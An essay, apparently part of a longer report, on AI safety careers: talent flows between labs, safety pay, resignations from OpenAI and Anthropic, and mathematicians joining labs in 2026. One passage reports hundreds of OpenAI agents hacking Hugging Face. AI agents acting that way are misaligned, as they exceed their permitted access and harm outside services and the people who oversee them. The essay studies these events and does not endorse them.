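Start-ups with a strong purpose have lost people too. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. Thinking Machines lost four of its co-founders in a year. The last to leave, Lilian Weng, said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Fortune (2026) points out that such start-ups can't match the cash that larger labs pay, and that employees may see start-up shares as riskier.

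Ratios of moves between two labs can mislead even when the counts are right. Suppose one lab has 4,000 staff and another has 1,000, and 1% of each moves to the other in a year. The smaller lab gains 40 people and loses 10, a ratio of four to one, although people at both were equally likely to switch. Fast growth also distorts retention figures. If a lab has doubled in size within a year, half of its staff have had little time to become unhappy and leave. A fair comparison would take everyone each lab hired in the same quarter and check what share remained two years later.

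*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace people who left AI jobs between 2010 and 2022 for another company in the same region. The top tenth of recruiting firms accounted for 56% of these moves in 2010 and 73% in 2022.

The study also estimated how much past hiring helps a firm to hire again, using a rule of the form

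new AI hires ∝ (past AI hires)^α

where an α of 1 means that a firm with ten times the past hires attracts ten times as many new ones. For AI jobs in the United States, α was 1.046, so such a firm would attract about 11.1 times as many. For other jobs it was 0.965, or about 9.2 times. We would expect this pattern if researchers wanted to join other good researchers. But the companies that hired the most before may simply have kept paying the most, and Li and colleagues can't separate the two.

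The leading American firms in recruiting changed more often in AI than in other jobs. A firm counts as central in the network of job moves if it attracts people from other firms that attract many people. In a typical year, 73% of the most central firms in the AI network stayed in that group, compared with 91% in the network for other jobs. Some of the extra turnover is probably noise, because there are fewer AI moves and a handful can change a firm's rank. Still, it suggests that an early lead in recruiting isn't permanent.

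These results are more useful as background than as evidence about frontier labs. The study identified AI jobs by searching for keywords in titles and descriptions, and the ten American firms it found most central in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors. Its data also end before the competition that followed ChatGPT's release.

The best test of whether mission keeps people at a lab may come when staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can freely sell their shares. Those who stayed mainly for the money would then have less reason to remain, especially if they joined early, when the share price was low. If Anthropic's safety researchers stayed while equally wealthy colleagues in other roles left, that would be good evidence that the purpose of the work matters. Mission can also make people leave, as shown by the departures over safety concerns covered in the next section.

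### Pay for safety work and pay for capabilities work

The claim that safety work pays badly combines two comparisons. A safety researcher may earn less than a capabilities researcher at the same lab. Or they may earn less because they work outside the labs, at an organization such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, or the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government.

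The earlier example compared capabilities work at a lab for $1 million with safety work at a nonprofit for $300,000, a gap of 1.20. How much of that gap comes from the type of work and how much from the employer depends on what the lab would pay the same person for safety work. The salaries below are invented.

| Lab's pay for safety work | Gap between kinds of work at the lab | Gap between the lab and the nonprofit | Share of the gap due to the employer |
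|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 1.20 | 100% |
| $900,000 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 91% |
| $500,000 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 42% |

For most researchers, the first two rows are probably closer to the truth. Safety and capabilities teams at a lab need many of the same skills, and staff can move between them, so a lab that paid safety researchers half as much would struggle to keep them. Both groups own shares in the lab, whereas METR and governments have no shares to offer. When a lab's value rises, the gap in total pay between its safety researchers and those outside it grows, even if nobody's salary changes.

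The third row may be closer for a few top researchers. Meta's very large pay packages went to people it hired to build more capable systems, and no safety researcher seems to have received a publicly reported offer of that size.

Job adverts could provide better evidence. California requires most employers to publish a salary range for each vacancy, and the British government publishes its own pay. Somebody could take one lab's adverts from a single month, compare salaries for safety and capabilities research at the same seniority, and then compare the safety salaries with those at METR and the AI Security Institute. The published ranges leave out shares, which are a large part of pay at frontier labs, so the comparison would understate the gap between employers.

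If most of the gap does come from the employer, a gifted researcher can do safety work at a lab without giving up much pay. A nonprofit that raised its salaries would then mainly attract people who already want to work on safety and would otherwise do so elsewhere. That could still be worth paying for, because a researcher outside the labs can publish a result that embarrasses one of them, and governments need some people who don't own shares in the companies to check their claims.

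### Does safety work bring prestige?

Prestige in AI research used to come mainly from universities, but companies now provide a large share of it. Chesterman and Loy point to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for work at Google DeepMind. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,000 AI papers with published code and found that mixed teams of academics and company researchers had more successful papers and code than purely academic teams.

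This may be compatible with the finding that researchers' papers have less impact after they move to industry, because that finding comes from tracking the same people over time, while Houssard compares different teams. Companies may hire people who were already likely to write successful papers. A famous company's name on a paper could also attract readers through prestige alone.

There is less evidence on how researchers regard safety work, but leading machine-learning conferences have given it awards. A paper on using debates between AI models to find true answers won a best-paper award at ICML in 2024, and a paper on why safety training is easy to undo won an award at ICLR in 2025. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, and about 70% thought safety research should have higher priority. The share may well be higher now.

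But people can think a kind of work should have more priority without admiring those who do it or wanting to join them, just as they can want more nurses without wanting to become one. A survey of prestige would ask researchers which of two equally paid jobs would impress their colleagues more, training a new model or testing it for deception. Capabilities researchers have an advantage here because millions of people may use a new model on the day it launches, while often nobody outside the company hears about an accident that a safety team prevented.

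The employer's reputation may matter more than the type of work. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School who studies AI safety, told Tiku that most people on his former office floor at MIT had some thought of working at Anthropic one day. He thinks the prospect of such a job can narrow what academics choose to study and recommend. In May 2026 Casper said publicly that he would never work for a big technology company. A friend on Capitol Hill had told him that lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with ties to the industry, so a researcher who makes the same choice may give up some influence over policy as well as pay.

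## Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic: who moved, who left and why

Safety staff at frontier labs know more about the job than recruits do, because they have seen how their company acts when safety conflicts with a launch date. They also often own shares in the company. Most decide privately whether to stay, but some who left OpenAI and Anthropic gave their reasons publicly.

### The founding of Anthropic

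At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with a handful of colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. The group included some of the people best able to build stronger models, so Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* is only partly right to describe the founders as departing safety staff. Amodei had helped lead the development of GPT-3, the largest language model of its day. Tom Brown had led much of its engineering, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had measured how models improve with size and computing power.

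Amodei has said that he and his colleagues left because they wanted to take safety more seriously as models grew, and that it is more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with somebody else's. He has denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason. OpenAI said it supported the move and expected the new project to focus less on products and more on research.

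That expectation held for about two years. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023 and now competes with OpenAI for customers and staff. Critics say that founding Anthropic added a competitor to a race its founders thought dangerous. Supporters can point to a policy Anthropic published in September 2023, which promised stronger safeguards once its models reached certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had asked the labs for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs without Anthropic's example.

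The founders also avoided much of what makes leaving hard, because they took their closest colleagues with them and kept doing the same research. Their shares later became worth billions, although nobody could have counted on that in 2021. Their move shows that some researchers will leave a lab over how it is run, but it is little evidence of what they would have sacrificed to do so.

### The Superalignment team

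OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find a way, within four years, to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of it.

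Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. But he had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier, which gave him other reasons to leave. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and would do it. The company said it was moving the team's members into other research groups to integrate their work more deeply.

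| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Led alignment | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness, a policy team | October 2024 | Nonprofit policy research |
| Lilian Weng | Led safety systems | November 2024 | Thinking Machines |

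Four of these five leaders went to another company that builds advanced AI. Only Brundage left the industry, because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Two ended up at Thinking Machines, a general AI start-up, and so left jobs that were mainly about safety. Leike changed employer but kept working on the same problem.

Schulman and Leike also gave conflicting reasons for leaving. Schulman said that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. Leike had said nearly the opposite three months earlier. Leike's resignation may have embarrassed OpenAI into improving its support, or Schulman may have been too polite to criticize the company.

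Less senior staff left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024. That August, he estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks), had fallen from about 30 to 16. He told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on AGI's risks met a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish. He suspected that many of his colleagues shared his worries, but could not speak for all of them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

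### Three departures in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. His posts had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's announcement, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, not safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his resignation took a researcher away from capabilities work. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had moved to Anthropic that year in search of more caution. He decided that neither company was acting responsibly, because both were racing to build AI that could improve itself, and he left the industry.

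Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). If the first instalment was worth $500,000 (an invented figure), staying those two months would have paid him the equivalent of $3 million a year on top of his salary. To turn that down, he must have strongly disliked the work or badly wanted people to believe him. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's value, so credibility was probably part of his reason.

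Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reports, but then published a plan to keep building. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, stayed at the company even though he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

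Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger and made opposite choices, so even very strong moral concern can favour either job.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided a similarly serious incident partly through luck. If Benton is right, moving to another lab would not have solved his problem, though Leike could reasonably hope in 2024 that such a move would solve his own.

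David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. Writing in The Atlantic, he argued that fixing problems after each launch guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to work like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, but said he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping a reactor or an aircraft safe. He concluded that the pressure for change had to come from outside.

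OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). News reports named no next employer for Robinson. He was still advertising for an editor to work on safety reports on 10 September, so either he decided to quit within a few weeks or he was recruiting for a team he already doubted, and nobody outside could have known which.

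### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Some people have moved the other way. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and founded a start-up called Mechanize. It builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise office tasks and are scored automatically, and developers can use the scores to train the models. Its stated goal is to automate all work. To indicate the size of the market, the founders noted that American workers together earn about $18 trillion a year.

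Epoch mostly did measurement and forecasting, so not all of its staff counted as safety researchers. But much of its funding came from people worried about AI, and many of its readers shared that worry. Some of them complained that donors who wanted to reduce the risk had in effect trained the founders of a capabilities company. They also feared that labs would stop seeing Epoch as neutral, or that its research had already been helping capabilities work. Other critics objected to the company's goal, because most people live on their wages.

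The founders replied that full automation would make goods so abundant that people could live better without wages, on income from investments or public benefits. They also argued that slower progress harms people, such as patients who die before AI finds a cure. And they thought somebody would automate work whatever they did, because the economic incentive is so large.

Abundance would help people without wages only if they had some claim on the new wealth, and Mechanize's founders could not promise that. The argument that automation is inevitable is odder, because if it were completely true, Mechanize would make no difference and its founders could not take credit for any cures. At most, they can claim to bring the benefits sooner, which would mean bringing the risks sooner too.

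Many safety staff at the labs start from a similar premise. Coxon told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. People who believe that nobody can stop the race can therefore still choose different jobs. The Mechanize founders were less afraid of where it leads. Funders of AI research should expect some grantees to end up sharing the founders' view, because studying the technology closely does not reliably make people more worried about it.

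### Is a job at a frontier lab a move toward safety?

If we define safety work by its aim, a researcher who moves from a lab's pretraining team to its alignment team has moved toward it. A move from a nonprofit to the same alignment team is harder to classify, because the aim of the work hasn't changed but the new employer profits from more capable models.

The main argument for working at a lab is access. Staff can study a model months before anyone outside sees it, look at its internal workings and run experiments that a nonprofit could not afford. They may also influence whether the company releases it. The week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. A critic outside the company could not have written and run those tests in time.

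One argument against doing safety work at these labs is that safety staff speed up development, as they did by helping to invent training from human feedback. A respected safety team also makes a lab more attractive to people who do other work. Coxon, for example, chose Anthropic for its caution and then worked on pretraining there.

Owning shares in a company or having friends there can also affect someone's judgement without their noticing. A researcher has a reason to find Anthropic's safety plan convincing if their savings are mostly in its stock, with a stock market listing on the way, or if their friends wrote the plan. This does not show that the plan is bad, and people outside the company have their own biases. Staff at a nonprofit that raises money to reduce AI risk, for example, would find it awkward to conclude that the risk is small.

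The labs also reorganise their safety staff often. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and AGI Readiness that October. Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had since dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team. In 2026 it merged its safety group into its research organisation. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems, announced in July that he was leaving. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff that the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web.

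Chen may be right about integration. A separate team can write excellent reports that nobody reads, and the cancelled Astra launch came after the merger. But OpenAI made much the same argument when it broke up Superalignment, and many of its safety researchers left that year anyway. Researchers inside a product group also report to someone who has to meet a launch date.

To see how much reorganisation could matter, suppose a researcher does one unit of useful safety work a year outside the labs, and would do two at a lab because of access to unreleased models. Each year after the first, there is some chance that the lab permanently moves the researcher to capabilities work.

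| Yearly chance of being moved | Expected years on safety, out of four | Safety work at the lab | Safety work outside | Expected years on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

At 20%, the lab job still produces about half again as much safety work, but it also adds a year of capabilities work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the extra year is. At 50%, the lab job is worse on both counts. These numbers are invented. A researcher can also refuse a transfer and resign, but only if they can afford to leave.

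The access argument is also weaker for people whom outside organisations can use well. METR has published an investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which it could hardly have done thoroughly without OpenAI's cooperation. Depending on a company's help is a weakness of outside work, because the company can withdraw it. This is also the best reason for some safety researchers to stay inside and argue for giving that help.

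### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio asked lab employees who put safety first to leave. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to more information and resources than the public has. But he thinks that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with preparing the next model for release. He also rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals, or China, would be worse.

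Bengio admits that he once explained away the dangers of his research because he loved doing it. This complicates his advice. He was a university professor at the time, so it didn't take a lab's shares or managers for him to fool himself. Someone who leaves a lab may escape the financial pressure and still believe whatever makes their new work seem important.

Bengio can also offer jobs to researchers who leave. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. This makes the call more practical, but it also makes him a competing employer, which is a reason to treat what he says with the same caution as statements from Altman or Amodei.

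A month earlier, Hubinger had argued in response to Coxon that if a company is going to build the system anyway, it needs people who take the danger seriously and say so. The same argument works as a reply to Bengio. Paul Christiano found a position between the two. He left OpenAI in 2021 and set up a nonprofit for alignment research. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, with a seat on the committee that has final approval over safety decisions, while warning that a catastrophic loss of control could come very soon. Few researchers will get such an offer, and Christiano got it partly because of his work since leaving OpenAI.

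The call makes more sense as advice to a group than to one person. A lab can replace a single safety researcher, perhaps with someone less worried. If 50 of the roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI left together, the company would struggle to replace them quickly and would have to explain their departure. But the 50 most likely to respond are those who care most about safety, so the remaining 150 would be less inclined to object to a launch. Bengio does not say how many would have to leave for the pressure on the company to outweigh the weaker opposition inside it.

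Six weeks later, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

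If the labs do keep their strongest models to themselves, both sides of the dispute would gain an argument. A safety job at a lab would be more valuable, because only insiders could study the most dangerous systems. But outsiders would know even less about what those insiders were helping to build, and would have to take more on trust.

### The people who stayed

Public resignations are not a representative sample of career decisions. Suppose OpenAI had 200 safety staff, 20 left in a year, and two of those published essays about safety. Newspaper readers would hear from only those two, and might assume that the other 18 left for the same reason, even though some left for a better offer or because they had a new baby. The 180 who stayed would have no occasion to explain why.

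Money has also affected which former staff speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the condition. Staff who left before that and said nothing may have stayed quiet because they were content or because they needed the money.

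People can also leave safety work without leaving the company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as OpenAI's head of preparedness in 2025 and became an intern there, working on uses of AI in health. A move like this would not show up in a count of resignations or a list of employers.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter is the best sign of how many worried people stay, and Fortune (2026) counts it among at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements since 2023. If all the signatories worked at the four labs in Olson's tally, they made up as much as a tenth of the staff. Only a tiny fraction of that number have publicly resigned over safety, so even people willing to sign their names to their worries about AI do not usually leave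 because of them.

The resignations show that some people will give up a lot of money over safety, and that leaving an employer often doesn't mean leaving the field, but they can't show how common either is. A fairer sample would start from a list made before anyone left, such as the 12 names on the Superalignment team's main paper, published in December 2023. They include Leike and Sutskever, who left, and Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who stayed at OpenAI and kept publishing safety research there. An interviewer could ask all 12 what they were offered elsewhere and why they took it or turned it down.

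## Mathematicians turning to AI in 2026

In 2026, mathematicians were joining the frontier labs while some safety staff were leaving. That year AI systems began to solve research problems that people had worked on for decades. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about arrangements of points in the plane. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. A month earlier Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had guessed that a proof would come around 2050.

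Results like these give mathematicians two reasons to think about AI. AI may leave them with little to do, and very powerful, possibly dangerous systems now look closer. A mathematician can act on the first reason without considering the second.

### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won gold at the IMO in 2003 and 2004, with a perfect score the second time, according to the IMO. In July 2026, aged 38, he received a Fields Medal in Philadelphia for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which links geometry and number theory. Afterwards, he said he would join OpenAI's safety team. Of the other three winners, one planned to continue working on differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, and one had no idea what to do next. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reported that Tsimerman is on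 leave from Toronto.

Tsimerman was concerned about AI at least a year before he won the medal. In July 2025, he and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, published *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five categories (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). The first covers disasters that nobody intends, for example if machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland and people starve. The other four cover killing intended by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or the AI itself.

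The paper is written for people who ask how AI could cause extinction, and deliberately proposes no solutions. It is good evidence of what worried Tsimerman, but it doesn't show that he had a technical idea for preventing extinction.

Tsimerman also became more pessimistic about his own profession. He said he would have accepted the unit distance result into any journal without hesitation. Cohen reports that by the time of the prize, Tsimerman had moved away from number theory and stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure that mathematics had a future. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes him as saying, the day after the announcement, that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. Some colleagues think AI will never build new theories.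 Tsimerman replied that people had earlier said it would never do contest problems, and then that it would never do research.

Tsimerman told the *Toronto Star* that AI safety is the most important question of our time and that the best place for him to work on it is inside a machine-learning lab (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). He wants to use the formal language and proof-checking of mathematics to measure AI's progress and understand its decisions. He evidently thinks work outside the labs is useful too, since in September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. The institute will skip academic peer review to publish quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

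### Which influences the record supports

Moral concern is the best-supported explanation. Tsimerman's paper with Critch came out ten months before the unit distance result, so AI's success at research mathematics can't have started his worry, though it may have made that worry more urgent. The paper is also better evidence than his interviews, because in 2025 he had no career decision to justify.

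Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI after winning the Fields Medal, but he had been concerned about AI well before then, so the prize at most affected how and when he moved. Its effect on the timing is uncertain, because medalists usually learn of the award some months before the ceremony and outsiders can't tell whether he chose OpenAI before or after he heard. The medal gave him an audience, and he said he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety. It also made the move less risky, since a Fields medalist on leave can presumably return to mathematics whenever he likes.

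The other influences are harder to judge. Critch may have acted as a kind of mentor, or Tsimerman may have sought him out because he was already worried. OpenAI very probably pays more than a university. Tsimerman had tenure and had written about extinction a year earlier, so we don't need a large salary to explain his interest in safety, but pay could help explain why he went to a lab rather than a nonprofit. Access to unreleased models could also help explain that choice, and it is closer to the reason he gave.

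### What his critics said

The German magazine Spektrum reported that the decision drew harsh criticism. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager, meaning that Tsimerman's particular gift would be wasted on work that doesn't need it.

The loss to mathematics when Tsimerman leaves depends mainly on how much of the work AI takes over. The loss is small if AI soon does everything a number theorist does, as he forecasts. Yu Deng, another of the 2026 medalists, expects mathematicians to supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in the technical details, in which case the loss is much greater. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later favours Tsimerman's forecast, although proving a known statement is not the same as inventing a theory. In either case, it is uncertain whether Tsimerman's ability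 will carry over to safety research, as it is for olympiad medalists.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, suggested a less flattering motive. He suggested that a Fields medalist has no bigger prize left to win, and that a competitive person may not enjoy mathematics now that AI agents have changed it. That could explain why someone would leave the field just after winning the medal, but it doesn't explain the paper on extinction.

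*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post by an academic mathematician, complains that eminent colleagues are going to OpenAI without having considered the risk of extinction for five minutes. This complaint fits Tsimerman less well than others, since he is the only other academic mathematician the author knows of who writes about that risk.

### What young mathematicians plan to do

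Most mathematicians are less free to change subject than a tenured prize-winner. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. Of the 266 who answered a question about their chance of staying in academic mathematics, 186 (69.9%) said it had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get an academic post.

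Brandenberger and colleagues asked contacts at other universities to forward the survey, and it also spread through group chats at conferences, so the sample isn't random, and they don't claim it is. People who were upset about AI had more reason to fill it in. If each institution had 80 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics (a guess), about 4,800 people could have answered, and fewer than 6% did. If those who didn't answer were half as likely as respondents to have grown more doubtful, the share for the whole group would be about 37%.

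The question also didn't measure how far the chance of staying had fallen. Mathematics would lose about nine of the 186 if each became five percentage points less likely to stay, and 93 if each became 50 points less likely. But the mood may well be worse now, because almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, and all of them answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

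The written comments help explain the doubts. Several people feared that a model would solve their problem before they did, and some had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work. Others could keep up by using AI but disliked the work that was left to them. One had got more done with AI than ever, but this made them more pessimistic because AI seemed likely to overtake them at the remaining tasks within about a year.

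Not everyone expects the profession to shrink. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematicians will still have plenty to do in interpreting AI's results and explaining them to each other. They want departments to consider talks, discussion and mentoring as well as papers when hiring. If universities did this soon, fewer young mathematicians would have to leave. But someone who went into mathematics to prove theorems may not want to spend their career interpreting and explaining AI's results.

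### How many chose safety

There seems to be no published count of mathematicians who have moved to AI, or of those who chose safety. The survey asked about leaving academic mathematics but not where people would go. Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the written comments, chosen at random, and three of these describe personal career plans. One person was considering AI safety, if they became worried enough about extinction and thought they could make a difference. Another would stay in mathematics until forced out, and the third wondered about studying something more applied. Three people answering a different question said that the danger to humanity mattered far more than anything happening to mathematics, but none of them mentioned changing jobs.

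The best-known mathematicians who have turned to AI mostly work on AI for mathematics. Alpöge is at Anthropic, and Sébastien Bubeck, another mathematician, is a research scientist at OpenAI. The number theorist Ken Ono joined Axiom, a start-up that builds AI to do mathematics. Their best-known work at these companies involves making AI better at mathematics or using it to get new results. Under the definition used here, building such systems is capabilities work, even if the person building them mainly wants to see a theorem proved.

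One of these four famous people, Tsimerman, chose safety, but that is almost no evidence of the share among the rest. Newspapers write about Fields medalists and solved conjectures, and would probably miss a postdoc who quietly joined a safety nonprofit. They would also miss mathematicians who work on safety without changing employer. One such mathematician, who replied to the forum post, had just published online more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety for other mathematicians to work on.

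A proper count is feasible because the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of doctorates, lists graduates by year and university. Somebody could take everyone who graduated from twenty departments between 2024 and 2026, find their current jobs, and ask those in AI about the main aim of their work.

### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

Mathematics has had a sudden influx of strong competitors before. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) examines what happened when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after their country broke up. Only 336 of them settled in the United States, where 29,392 American mathematicians were already active, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 6.8 for the Americans.

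The study relies on the fact that the two countries had specialised in different subjects during decades with little contact. In integral equations, Soviet mathematicians had published 1.4 papers for every American one, but in statistics only 0.06. The newcomers therefore competed directly with some Americans and hardly at all with others. Borjas and Doran compared the two groups before and after 1992 with a rule of the form

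papers per year = person's usual rate + year effect + experience effect + θ × overlap × after

"After" is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before. "Overlap" is the correlation, across 63 fields, between the share of a person's earlier papers in each field and the Soviet share. It is 1 if the person's interests matched the Soviet pattern exactly and 0 if they were unrelated to it.

The estimate of θ was −0.13. Over the 17 years to 2008, an American with complete overlap would have published 0.13 × 17 = 2.2 fewer papers than one with none, about a third of the average of 6.8. Complete overlap is an extreme case, so few people lost that much. Among the ten Americans who had published most before 1990, the highest overlap was 0.63, which implies a loss of about 1.4 papers.

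Americans in the exposed fields also became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the ones the Americans didn't write, so there is no sign that the total number of papers grew much.

If AI has a similar effect, many results will appear while the people who would have produced them struggle to find posts. The comparison is loose, because a Soviet émigré took a job that an American might have had, whereas an AI model doesn't fill a faculty post. But AI could still leave someone without a post. A respondent to the 2026 survey imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use and a postdoc at $40,000 a year.

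The émigrés were also concentrated in a few subjects, so most American mathematicians faced little competition from them. AI is producing results across mathematics, which makes it harder for mathematicians to avoid by changing fields, and harder for economists to find an unaffected comparison group. The influx also happened once, while the models keep improving. These differences suggest that AI will push more people out than the émigrés did.

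Unlike the newcomers, AI can help mathematicians with their own problems at any hour, and some survey respondents were grateful for it. American mathematicians did get some help from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, took one newcomer a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But the exposed Americans still published less overall, so access to new ideas didn't make up for the competition.

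The study is of limited use for safety recruiting because its data come from publications and doctoral records. These records can show that someone stopped publishing mathematics, but not whether they went to a bank, a software company or a school.

### What Fields medalists do after the prize

Tsimerman's change of subject is less unusual for a Fields medalist than it looks. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared medalists with "contenders", who had won at least one of six other major mathematics prizes but not the Fields Medal. Which group someone fell into depended partly on luck, because the medal is awarded only every four years, to at most four people aged 40 or under. Oded Schramm, a leading probabilist, would almost certainly have won it if he had been born three weeks and a day later.

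Medal winners and contenders published at similar rates until the year of the medal, after which the winners published less. The winners also began to write in unfamiliar fields, some outside pure mathematics, much more often than the contenders did. Borjas and Doran attribute about half of the fall in output to the time it takes to learn a new field. They think that the prestige and better income prospects let winners work on whatever interests them.

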